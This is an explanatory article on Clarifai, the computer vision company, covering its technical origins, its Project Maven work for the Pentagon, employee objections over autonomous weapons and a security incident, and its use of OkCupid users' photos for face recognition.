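# Clarifai: Project Maven, employee dissent and military computer vision

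## What was Clarifai, and what did it build for Project Maven?

Clarifai is an American company that sells computer vision software, which labels what appears in images and video. Matt Zeiler founded it in New York in 2013, while he was a doctoral student, and its early customers were mostly websites and online shops. In 2017 the US Department of Defense hired it for Project Maven, a programme begun that year that applies machine learning to drone and satellite imagery. Some of Clarifai's staff objected, Zeiler defended the work in public, and the company later sought more such work. Clarifai also used photos from the dating site OkCupid for face recognition, and it later began running language models. In May 2026 Zeiler and his core team moved to Nebius, a cloud-computing company, as part of a deal.

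### The network behind the company

Zeiler did his doctoral work at New York University under the computer scientist Rob Fergus. He studied convolutional networks, which are neural networks that recognise images by applying learned filters in successive layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes one in enough detail for a reader to trace an image through it.

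The input is a colour image cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 147 weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. A high total means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, for instance an edge at a certain angle. The network then moves the filter two pixels (the "stride") and repeats the calculation. The totals from across the image form a grid called the "feature map".

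Next the network replaces every negative total with zero, which in symbols is relu(x) = max(x, 0). It then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood of the map. This step, max pooling, shrinks the map and makes the output depend less on exactly where the edge fell. After a further adjustment for contrast, the image has become 96 maps of 55 by 55 values. The second layer applies its own filters to those maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and the third, fourth and fifth layers build on one another in the same way. Two final layers combine the 9,216 numbers that are left, and the network ends with a score z for each of 1,000 categories. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

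p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(1000))]

Training sets the filters automatically. The network processes a labelled image, and an algorithm measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right category. The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Zeiler and Fergus went through 1.3 million images 70 times, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. "Inference" means running the trained network on new images without changing its weights.

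By 2013 networks of this kind already labelled photographs better than any other method, but researchers knew little about what the middle layers responded to. First-layer filters act on pixels, so they can be printed as small pictures, but higher filters act on the output of other filters, and people can't interpret them when they are printed.

Zeiler and Fergus ran the network backwards. They picked one value in one feature map, set every other value in that layer to zero, and projected what remained down to the pixels, one layer at a time. Pooling has no exact inverse because it discards everything except the maximum, so they recorded the position of each maximum on the way up and put the value back there on the way down. They then set negative values to zero again and applied the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally. The result is a picture of the parts of the original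 image that caused the chosen activation.

The pictures showed that second-layer maps responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer maps to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects in varying poses. One fifth-layer map responded most strongly to photos that seemed to have little in common. The projection showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

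They also used the method to find faults in the network that had won the previous year's ImageNet contest, built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and its stride of four pixels left artefacts in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and halved the stride. On validation images, top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses) fell from 18.1% in their replication of the older network to 16.5%. Averaging the predictions of six networks gave an error of 14.8% on the test set.

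In the paper, Zeiler and Fergus also kept all the trained layers fixed except the last, which they replaced and trained on a different collection of photos, Caltech-256. With six example images per category, they beat the best published result, which had used ten times as many. This mattered for the business that followed, because a company could train one large network at great expense and then adapt it cheaply to each customer's categories. The method worked less well on PASCAL, a collection of full scenes with several objects in each, where the adapted network came 3.2 percentage points behind the best method. Drone video resembles PASCAL's scenes much more than Caltech-256's photos.

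### ImageNet 2013

ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on it. Zeiler entered the 2013 classification task, which had 1,000 categories, as a one-man team called Clarifai. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), his five entries took the top five places.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Clarifai, several models plus one trained on 5,000 categories | 11.2% |
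| Clarifai, several models, contest data only | 11.7% |
| Clarifai, single model | 12.5% |
| National University of Singapore, best entry | 13.0% |
| Zeiler and Fergus, entered jointly as "ZF", best entry | 13.5% |

Clarifai's best result used outside training data, but the company would have won without it, because a single Clarifai model trained on the contest's own images beat every other team's combinations of models. Zeiler wrote in his note to the organisers that the visualisation method had helped him choose the design. His separate academic entry with Fergus came third among the teams.

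### Selling image recognition

Clarifai turned this into a service that other companies' programs could call over the internet. A customer sent in an image or video and got back a list of labels with probabilities. Clarifai offered ready-made models for food, travel and "not safe for work" material, and a general model that, according to the company, covered up to 11,000 concepts by late 2018. The first customer, in 2014, was a wedding website, Style Me Pretty. In 2016 Clarifai added visual search and let customers train models on their own categories. By 2017 it had about 100 customers, including Unilever, Ubisoft and BuzzFeed.

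Investors put $100 million into Clarifai over three main rounds. Union Square Ventures led the first, of $10 million, in April 2015, and Menlo Ventures led the second, of $30 million, in October 2016. New Enterprise Associates led the third, of $60 million, in October 2021, well after the Maven controversy.

Clarifai's commercial business was weaker than its customer list suggests. Bloomberg's 2018 article *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*, the fullest account from the time of the Maven work, reported that most contracts were small and a few customers brought in most of the revenue. A person with knowledge of the finances described 2017 sales as slow. The company also lost its vice presidents of product, engineering and research. Zeiler told Bloomberg that Clarifai had no cash-flow problems and had made a profit in some recent months.

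Some years before Maven, Clarifai's staff had discussed whether to refuse certain customers, including the military and pornography companies that wanted software to classify videos by the acts in each scene. Three people with knowledge of the conversation told Bloomberg that the company decided to avoid both. Zeiler agreed that such discussions took place but said he had never ruled out working with the military. Bloomberg cites no written policy, so the accounts rest on memory. The staff may well have heard a principle where Zeiler meant only "not for now". Some of them later believed that he had reversed a decision without asking them.

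### What Maven asked of its contractors

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in a memo of 26 April 2017. Its first job was to work on full-motion video, the continuous footage that drones and aircraft send to military analysts. People had to watch this footage to find anything in it, and the Pentagon wanted software to review it first.

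That calls for object detection, which means marking where things such as vehicles or people appear in an image and labelling each one. Detection is harder than classification, the task Clarifai had won, because it requires working out how many objects there are and where, rather than giving one answer for the whole image. ImageNet also ran a detection task in 2013, and the best entry, from a University of Amsterdam team, scored a mean average precision of 0.23 out of a possible 1. Clarifai is not listed in the results for that task.

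Typically, people first draw labelled boxes around the vehicles, buildings and people in thousands of video frames. By December 2017 Maven's labellers had done this for 150,000 images, with a million expected a month later. A contractor trains a network on those examples. In one common design, the software then proposes many candidate boxes in a frame of new video, scores them, and discards any that overlap a higher-scoring one. The remaining boxes appear with labels over the picture on the analyst's screen. The analyst decides whether a box marked "vehicle" really contains a vehicle, whether it matters, and whom to tell.

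The analyst's check matters more when the objects are rarer. In an example with invented numbers, a detector examines 10,000 regions of footage, 100 of which contain a vehicle. It finds 90% of the vehicles, giving 90 true alerts, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 regions, giving 99 false ones. Only 90 of the 189 alerts, about 48%, are right. If just 10 of the regions contained a vehicle, the same detector would give 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alert in twelve would be right.

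The software still saves a lot of work here, since the analyst looks at 189 regions rather than 10,000. But nobody will check the ten vehicles it missed unless somebody watches the footage anyway. Engineers can set the detector to flag more regions, which catches some of the ten but also causes more false alarms. Even a correct box shows only that a vehicle is there, not who is in it.

Maven's leaders described the programme as support for human decisions, not as an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The difference is what happens after the detector draws a box around an object. The detector would work in much the same way in either system, which is a large part of why engineers could disagree about what they were building. Detectors are also dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military purposes. Software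 that finds a truck from the air can help find survivors of a flood.

### Clarifai's contract

The Pentagon hired Clarifai in the summer of 2017. Amy Liu, an employee on the project who later complained to the Defense Department about an alleged security breach, said the contract was worth $7 million for six months. Hers is the only public figure, and Clarifai declined to comment on the contract's size. The figure is at least plausible, since press estimates put Google's Maven contract at around $9 million.

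About ten people at Clarifai worked on Maven. If Liu's figure is right, the contract brought in about $700,000 per person for half a year, and the total was more than a sixth of the $40 million that investors had put into the company by then. Three people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that Maven was significantly larger than any of Clarifai's commercial deals. Zeiler offered the team financial incentives and warned them that they might have to work through holidays. One former employee called the contract a lifeline, but Zeiler disputed that. He saw it as a tryout with the Defense Department and thought government work might grow faster than the commercial side.

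Clarifai's share of Maven is harder to determine. Bloomberg puts the programme's allocation for the 2018 fiscal year at $16 million, while other accounts put its initial funding at $70 million. The budget is now classified, according to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme.

Zeiler wrote in Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018) that the project used the same version of the company's technology that any developer could access. Sean Alger, Clarifai's head of government sales, told Bloomberg that the company had products for aerial and satellite imagery that "detect objects and the type of object". Neither man described the models or gave accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot tell how well they worked.

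### The procurement records

The evidence is better for the years after 2018, when Clarifai's Maven work came through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. In *How AI Innovation Transformed the Battlefield*, ECS calls itself a lead prime contractor on Maven since 2017, responsible for bringing in other companies and fitting their work together. That is marketing material, but federal spending records support its main point. Poulson (2021) went through those records for the research group Tech Inquiry and, in *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, identified three Maven-related contracts with ECS Federal, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. Poulson (2022) notes in *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven* that the Pentagon's Inspector General separately counted three Maven contracts with ECS Federal between September 2018 and February 2020. Kubera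 and Pavement are on both lists.

Clarifai ranks second among the AI and analytics subcontractors on Poulson's three contracts, a high rank for a company that had roughly a hundred employees in 2018. It and its government subsidiary received $25.2 million between August 2019 and March 2021, behind Microsoft's $31.6 million and just ahead of Palantir's $24.2 million.

The payment descriptions also give the best available list of what Clarifai did:

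- models for full-motion video, including their deployment on classified networks
- machine learning for still images from satellite sensors that record several bands of light
- "Development of Facial Recognition"
- a filter for "not safe for work" images in captured enemy material and publicly available information

The filter is close to a product Clarifai already sold to web forums, which fits Zeiler's statement about ordinary commercial technology. The satellite models and the face recognition look more like custom work. Zeiler made that statement in June 2018, before any of these payments, so it may have been accurate then but a poor description of the later work.

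These records don't show the size of the 2017 contract, because the earliest of the three ECS contracts began in September 2018 and the first payment to Clarifai came almost a year later. The records are also incomplete. They don't list Google as a subcontractor, although the Pentagon confirmed that Google worked under ECS Federal. More recently, Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the government had deleted the public record of Pavement, a $142 million contract. A defence official cited procurement rules that allow agencies to withhold contracts on national security grounds. The $25.2 million is therefore best read as a minimum for what Clarifai earned from Maven.

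### Maven after Clarifai's first contract

Maven grew from a video project into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose and rank targets. In January 2023, its targeting work moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military. In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, then running Anthropic's language model Claude, to find and prioritise targets, and struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to the Washington Post. There is no public evidence that Clarifai's software was involved.

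## Why did employees object, and how did Zeiler answer?

Clarifai's employees made three complaints about Maven, any of which could be valid even if the others weren't. Several employees said that Zeiler had hidden what the project was. Amy Liu said the company had kept quiet about a break-in to its servers. A group led by Liz O'Sullivan, who ran Clarifai's data operations, feared that the company's software would end up in autonomous weapons.

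### Secrecy about the project

The Maven team worked in a windowless room with covered glass doors, according to a 2019 NPR report, republished as KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*. O'Sullivan, who did not work on the project, told Angwin (2021) about cameras in the ceiling, monitoring software on the team's laptops and colleagues who no longer came to lunch. She and others knew only that the government was paying well. When they eventually heard the name Project Maven, they looked up its website and found that the project involved drone imagery of the Middle East.

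Working in closed rooms is normal for sensitive defence projects, and Zeiler told NPR that the contract required secrecy. The more serious charge is that the people working there didn't know what they were building. Three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler at first did not fully explain the project even to those working on it, and that this had not happened with any other contract. Someone who worked on the project told NPR that many of the team were unclear about what the technology was for. Zeiler wrote in his June 2018 post for Clarifai that every member of the team knew the nature of the work. He later told NPR that he had briefed everyone before they wrote any code.

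The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what the rest of the company was told. Zeiler wrote that Clarifai had disclosed the project to staff "as a government initiative" once the first contract was final. That description would not have told them that the work was for military drones, which fits what O'Sullivan remembers. The accounts do conflict about what the project team was told, and nobody has published the briefing. Perhaps Zeiler told the engineers that they would be detecting objects in drone video, but said little about what the military would do with the detections. The former employees spoke anonymously, but two news organisations heard much the same story from them, and Zeiler had an obvious interest in denying it.

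According to the post, two employees no longer wanted to work on Maven, and Clarifai reassigned them. About ten people worked on the project, so they may have been a fifth of the team. At least two employees left the company because they thought military work would take over the rest of the business. One told Bloomberg that such work would be fine at Palantir, but that Clarifai's culture "was kind of the opposite". The objectors couldn't say how many colleagues agreed with them, and former employees told NPR that plenty of people were comfortable with Maven. Sean Alger, the head of government sales, cited an internal poll with a positive result but gave no figures.

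### Amy Liu and the security incident

Liu, a former marketing executive, made Clarifai's part in Maven public through an interview with Wired, which published its story on 12 June 2018. Zeiler at first declined to confirm to Wired that Clarifai was involved. He posted his defence of the work the day after the story appeared.

Reports differ on what Liu filed. Bloomberg describes a complaint to the Department of Defense, while Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* describes a lawsuit against Clarifai. She certainly sued, because she gave a redacted copy of the suit to Infosecurity Magazine, which quoted it in *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server*. She may also have complained to the department, but lawyers call the document that opens a lawsuit a "complaint", so Bloomberg may have confused the two.

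In the suit, Liu alleged that on or about 7 November 2017 Clarifai discovered that someone in Russia, or using a Russian internet address, had hacked its systems. She claimed that the intruder might have got into the company's servers easily, and that during the investigation somebody "accidentally" deleted a file, destroying some of the evidence. She said Clarifai forced her out because she insisted on telling the Pentagon. By her account, the company gave her a choice between immediate dismissal and resigning with six weeks' pay if she signed an agreement not to disclose the hack. Clarifai said it had dismissed her for lawful business reasons.

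The law requires defence contractors to report some incidents of this kind. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, quotes the federal rule, 32 CFR 236.4. It applies when an incident affects a covered system, the defence information on it, or the contractor's ability to provide critical support. The contractor must then review what the intruder may have compromised and "rapidly report" the incident to the Department of Defense, defined in the regulations as within 72 hours of discovery. Two people told Wired that Clarifai waited at least several weeks, according to Axios.

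Zeiler denied that any customer's information had been at risk. He said Clarifai had found an "untargeted bot", an automated program that attacks whatever machines it can reach, on an isolated research server. An outside security firm determined that the bot had not accessed any data, algorithms or code. He added that government customers did not use Clarifai's own infrastructure, and that the company had voluntarily told its customers and the Pentagon's Maven team about the bot.

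Much of this is compatible with Liu's story. An untargeted bot can operate through a Russian address. Zeiler also wrote that Clarifai told customers only after a full assessment, including an external audit, which could easily have taken several weeks. According to an incident report that Wired saw, the intruder could have compromised all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data, while the security firm's finding was about what the bot actually accessed. That finding is less reassuring if somebody did delete evidence.

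Whether Clarifai broke the rule depends mostly on what was on the server. If it held no defence information and Maven didn't depend on it, the duty to report may never have applied. If it held Maven code or data, a delay of several weeks was far too long. Neither the audit nor the incident report is public. Liu later declined to speak to Bloomberg, saying she had reached a settlement that forbade it. So no court ruled on her claims, and the settlement shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

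### The letter and the meeting of January 2019

O'Sullivan joined Clarifai in early 2017, and her team collected and labelled the images the company used to train its models. On the night of 16 January 2019 she sent Zeiler a three-page letter and copied it to the whole staff. *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019) reports that she wrote it on behalf of a group of employees. She asked who Clarifai's customers were, whether the company would vet how they used its products, and whether the technology would go into weapons. She also asked Zeiler to commit to a series of ethical measures and to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

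O'Sullivan has misdated that pledge. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), she wrote that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk led it in 2014. In Nobel Women's Initiative's *I was ready to risk it all*, she dated a similar letter to 2012. But she told Angwin that the pledge came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and the institute released it in July 2018, four months after Hawking died. University of Colorado Boulder's *CU Engineering faculty respond to lethal autonomous weapons pledge* (2018) followed within weeks. O'Sullivan was probably thinking of a 2015 open letter calling for a ban, which Hawking and Musk did sign. She was therefore asking Zeiler to join a campaign that was only six months old and had begun after Clarifai took on Maven.

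About a week after the letter, Zeiler answered it at a company meeting. Nobody has published a recording, so his words are known only through employees and the press, whose accounts differ. O'Sullivan told NPR he said that the technology was likely to be used for weapons, "and autonomous weapons at that". In her ACLU essay, she described what he would sell rather than what customers would do, writing that he was "totally willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to our government".

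Zeiler later confirmed the prediction in an interview carried by KQED. He said that Clarifai would not build missiles but that its technology would be useful for them, and that through the Pentagon and other contractors, "I do think it will make its way into autonomous weapons". He did not present this as a reason to stop. O'Sullivan's harsher wording therefore fairly represents his position, though perhaps not his exact words. She resigned the day after the meeting.

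The meeting also seems to have ended the plan for an ethics post. In 2018 Zeiler had told Bloomberg that Clarifai had spent several months developing an ethics department, and O'Sullivan says colleagues had nominated her to work with the board on ethics oversight. The New York Times reported that Zeiler told staff at the meeting that internal ethics officers did not suit a company as small as Clarifai. His explanation is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, since Clarifai was about as small when he made it. By the time of the meeting, the company had also funded an 11-person government sales office.

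### The arguments over autonomous weapons

O'Sullivan objected to some weapons with automation, but not all. She set aside landmines and homing missiles, and took as her example the Israeli Harop, a drone that searches for enemy radar signals by itself and dives into the source. A drone can find a radar station by its transmissions, but it has to recognise vehicles or people by sight, which requires the kind of object detection Clarifai was building for Maven. She also explained that armies want such weapons because an enemy can jam the video link a remote pilot depends on.

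Her first argument was that vision models make mistakes. In NBC's *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*, she recalled that whenever her team fixed one of a model's mistakes by adding photos, another appeared. Models recognise things that resemble their training images, and a change in light, weather or camera angle can make them fail. One of Clarifai's models labelled a baby as a bicycle, and none of the engineers could tell her why. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose by making small changes to an image that a person would hardly notice.

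Zeiler replied that better technology would save American soldiers and reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate. He told NPR that in the worst case there might be a person at the other end, but often the target would be a weapons cache or a bridge. This is a reasonable argument for helping analysts, who do miss things. It's much weaker for autonomous weapons, which would fire on false alerts that an analyst could throw out.

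Bridges are also the easy case, because an attacker needs to know little more than that the target is a bridge. An attacker needs to know much more about a person. O'Sullivan said that the best software can detect a person but cannot determine whether somebody has forced that person to work for the enemy. She told Angwin that the claim of superior accuracy was "a faith-based argument", and that even a real improvement could lead to more deaths if it came with more attacks. To take invented numbers, suppose that 10 of every 100 strikes hit the wrong target. If autonomy halved that rate but armies launched 1,000 strikes instead of 100, mistaken strikes would rise from 10 to 50. Neither she nor Zeiler offered measurements of real systems, so this part of the dispute stayed theoretical.

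She also worried about hacking. If a drone can receive a command to shut down, a hacker may be able to send it commands too, and could turn a whole swarm against its owners. Remotely piloted drones are also vulnerable, arguably more so, because they need a constant communications link. But a designer who removes the link to keep hackers out also removes the means of calling the weapon back.

Her argument about accountability was stronger. Programmers often can't explain why a trained network gave a particular output, so it might be impossible to say why a wrongful killing happened. A soldier can use moral judgment and answer for the decision. A court could still hold the commander who launched the weapon responsible, but it's not obvious how much blame a commander deserves for a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. Zeiler didn't answer this in his post.

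O'Sullivan also argued that autonomous weapons would make war more likely, because governments find it easier to attack when their own soldiers are safe. Some of her evidence was poor. She cited S.L.A. Marshall's book *Men Against Fire* for the claim that over 70% of bullets in the Second World War were not aimed to kill. Marshall claimed instead that most infantrymen in combat didn't fire at all, and historians doubt that he had the data. Her main point doesn't depend on him, but it also applies to the remotely piloted drones that the United States already had. Autonomy adds speed and numbers, which she feared would leave people watching a battle they could no longer follow.

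Zeiler answered that China and other countries were already working on such weapons, and that the United States needed to keep up for its national security. O'Sullivan wanted a treaty instead, and pointed to the international norms against chemical and biological weapons. So far, events have favoured Zeiler's pessimism. O'Sullivan told Angwin that by 2021, eight years of United Nations talks had achieved very little, and the United States was among the countries blocking a ban. She also accepted that inspectors would have to be able to check compliance, which is harder when the banned feature may be a few lines of software. Still, while Zeiler's argument suggests that a country without autonomous weapons might be at a disadvantage, it doesn't make the weapons any safer.

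The letter also raised a problem specific to people in the technology business. O'Sullivan asked whether it was "even possible" for a private company to know that nobody would combine its aerial detection software with an armed drone. In the ACLU essay, she wrote that Maven might be a tool for counting things or a targeting system for autonomous drones, and that a worker had no way to tell. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* likewise argues that companies can't ensure that the military won't repurpose software they built for something harmless.

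Zeiler partly answered the objections by saying that Maven ran on ordinary commercial technology. If that was true, a refusal by Clarifai might have changed little, since the Pentagon could have signed up like any other customer. But Clarifai would also have had little control over where its software went, which was O'Sullivan's point. Zeiler's argument doesn't cover the custom work that Clarifai apparently did later.

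Zeiler also stressed civilian uses such as search and rescue, and asked Bloomberg's reporter to imagine a child stolen from a grocery store. Those uses are a good reason to build detectors, but they are a reason to sell them to the Pentagon only if the military money pays for the civilian product, which it may well have done at Clarifai.

By the end, O'Sullivan feared that the software would end up in autonomous weapons, and Zeiler expected it to. They disagreed about whether a company should accept that.

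### What Pentagon policy required

O'Sullivan made official policy sound stricter than it was when she wrote in 2019 that it demanded a "human in the loop" for every decision to kill, with a loophole that let officials approve an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2012, amended 2017), then in force, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required rigorous testing and, for many kinds of autonomous weapon, review by senior officials before development and again before use.

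Human judgment in this sense does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might choose an area, a time and a type of target, then release a weapon that finds and attacks individual targets itself. Officials could decide, depending on the circumstances, that this was an appropriate level of judgment. So the directive would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Clarifai's detectors in the way O'Sullivan feared, and Zeiler's prediction did not imply that anyone would break the rules.

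The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), issued that January, kept the same phrase. It added a senior oversight group and required systems that use AI to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the directive, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the department for not clarifying the old wording.

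The rules may become looser. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to warn against any revision that cut back testing or commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared.

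### Google and Anthropic

Clarifai stayed in Maven, while Google's employees got their company to leave. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter, several resigned, and in 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract. Google could also easily afford to lose a contract of that size, whereas Clarifai had no commercial deal as large. Alger told Bloomberg that Google was one of his largest competitors and that its withdrawal could only improve his chances. In 2026, however, Google was reportedly close to a deal for classified military use of its Gemini model, and over 560 employees objected, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

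At Anthropic in 2026, the objection came from management. The company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, so the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*.

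## How did Clarifai get and use OkCupid users' faces?

Six months after resigning from Clarifai over drones, O'Sullivan said in The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face* (2019) that she had also been protesting against the way technology companies collect people's faces. She had overseen one such collection at Clarifai. Zeiler confirmed to the newspaper that the company had built a face database with photos from OkCupid.

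### How software compares faces

Face recognition software first finds the face in a photo, then crops and turns it so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly standard positions. A convolutional network converts the result into a list of numbers, often a few hundred of them, called a "template". Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, described the template as a "representation of you" that the system keeps in a database, in a column reproduced in *Automated facial recognition* (2011). To compare two faces, the software calculates the distance between their templates a and b:

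d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

If the distance is below a threshold that the operator has chosen, the software reports a match.

The network has to learn to give photos of the same person similar numbers. In one common method, it processes three photos at a time. Photos A and P show the same person, and photo N shows somebody else. The training algorithm then calculates an error:

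L = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

Here m is a margin the engineers set. Suppose that A and P are 0.6 apart, A and N are 0.9 apart, and the margin is 0.5. The error is 0.2, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to bring A and P closer together and move A and N further apart. Once N is at least 0.5 further from A than P is, the error is zero and the algorithm doesn't change the weights.

Developers need several photos of each person, taken in different light and at different angles, so that the network learns to ignore those differences. They also need photos of many people, so that it learns which differences distinguish one person from another. If the collection contains few people from some ethnic group, the network gets little practice at telling them apart and will confuse them more often. A dating site is a very good source because its members upload several ordinary snapshots each. The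 developer doesn't need their names, only a record of which photos belong to the same account.

Small error rates add up when the software compares one face with a whole database. Hypothetically, if it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, a search through a million faces will return about ten wrong people. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States were tied to such mistakes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, was jailed for 17 months. There is no public evidence that Clarifai's software was involved in any of these cases.

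### The transfer of September 2014

In September 2014 Zeiler emailed Maxwell Krohn, one of OkCupid's founders. He wrote that Clarifai was collecting data and that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to court documents quoted in Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, later investigated the data transfer. According to its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. OkCupid's president and its chief technology officer helped arrange it. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work for OkCupid in return. The companies signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the photos.

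The complaint also says that all of OkCupid's founders had a financial stake in Clarifai. Some of the money came through Corazon, a Chicago venture capital fund. Its principals included Krohn and another OkCupid founder, Sam Yagan, according to the *Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in a lawsuit over the photos. Krohn provided the photos from his personal email account.

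The dating company Match had bought OkCupid in 2011, so the founders were giving away another company's data to Clarifai, in which they had personal stakes. Clarifai raised its first $10 million round seven months later. The FTC did not publish the size of the founders' stakes, so it's hard to tell how much they stood to gain. They may simply have wanted to help a start-up they liked.

Zeiler told The New York Times that Clarifai used the photos to build a service that identifies a person's age, sex and race from their face. This is a classification task, like the ImageNet contest, and it requires photos labelled with the correct answers. OkCupid's demographic data may well have supplied those labels. Clarifai probably also used the photos for recognising individuals. The Illinois court's opinion describes thousands of face templates that Clarifai made from its database to train recognition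 algorithms, although at that stage the judge was resolving factual disputes in the plaintiff's favour.

It's unclear how many people were in the photos. The FTC refers to "millions" of users, but the woman who sued in Illinois had uploaded about five pictures. If that was typical and Clarifai received all of each user's photos, three million photos would show about 600,000 people.

### Zeiler's sales policy

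In the same 2019 interview, Zeiler said that Clarifai would sell face recognition to foreign governments, militaries and police departments under the right circumstances. The article does not specify those circumstances, so his condition excluded no particular buyer or use. He did not think it made sense to rule out sales to entire countries. He asked for "some level of trust with tech companies like Clarifai" to put the technology to good use.

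Clarifai's other plans for collecting faces gave reason not to rely on its judgment alone. Zeiler said the company had started work on a tool to gather images from Insecam, a website that taps into surveillance cameras without authorisation. Clarifai dropped the project in 2018 after some employees protested, before it had gathered any images. He also said that a large social media company, which he would not name, had agreed to let Clarifai train face recognition on its users' images, and that the network's terms of service allowed this.

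Military sales were a real possibility, since Clarifai's Maven payments from August 2019 on included money for face recognition. Nobody has shown that the OkCupid photos contributed to that work.

### Stein v. Clarifai

Jordan Stein, an OkCupid user in Illinois, learned about the photos from the Times article. On 13 February 2020 she sued Clarifai in a state court in Chicago on behalf of herself and other Illinois residents (*Stein v. Clarifai, Inc*, 2020). She sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires companies to get consent before collecting face data and lets individuals sue. She alleged that Clarifai had taken her facial data without consent, profited from it, and broken the act's rules on keeping and destroying such data.

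According to The National Law Review, a person who wins a BIPA suit can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, even without an actual injury. If the database had included 50,000 Illinois residents and each had won $1,000, Clarifai would have owed $50 million, more than the $40 million investors had put into the company by then.

The case moved to federal court, where Clarifai argued that its ties to Illinois were too weak for a court there to hear the claim. On 16 March 2021 Judge Sara Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois agreed. For a court to hear a claim against a company with no base in its state, the company must have aimed the conduct at issue at that state. Stein pointed out that Corazon was in Chicago, but she couldn't show that Krohn had acted for the fund when he provided the photos, or that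 he had any other connection to Illinois. She also pointed to Clarifai's sales of its demographic model in the state, but these had earned the company only about seven cents, from two customers who used the model up to 58 times at $1.20 per thousand operations.

Judge Ellis contrasted this with a case against Clearview AI, another face recognition company, which had negotiated a contract with the Illinois Secretary of State. She also relied on Clarifai's statement that it did not know where the OkCupid users lived, which Stein had not rebutted. The FTC later alleged that Clarifai received location information for each user, which makes that statement look doubtful. This information would have given Stein a better argument, although Clarifai may never have looked at the locations, and knowing that some of the faces belonged to Illinois residents might not have been enough for jurisdiction.

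The dismissal was "without prejudice", so Stein could sue again elsewhere. On 10 March 2022 she filed a new class action in Delaware, according to Law360's *Stein v. Clarifai, Inc* (2022). Clarifai is a Delaware corporation, so it had little basis to object to the court's jurisdiction there. Bloomberg Law's *Clarifai Accused of Scraping Biometric Data from OKCupid Photos* (2022) reported that the new complaint again alleged that Clarifai had extracted face templates from the photos, trained an algorithm on them and sold the technology around the country. Nobody seems to have reported how the case ended.

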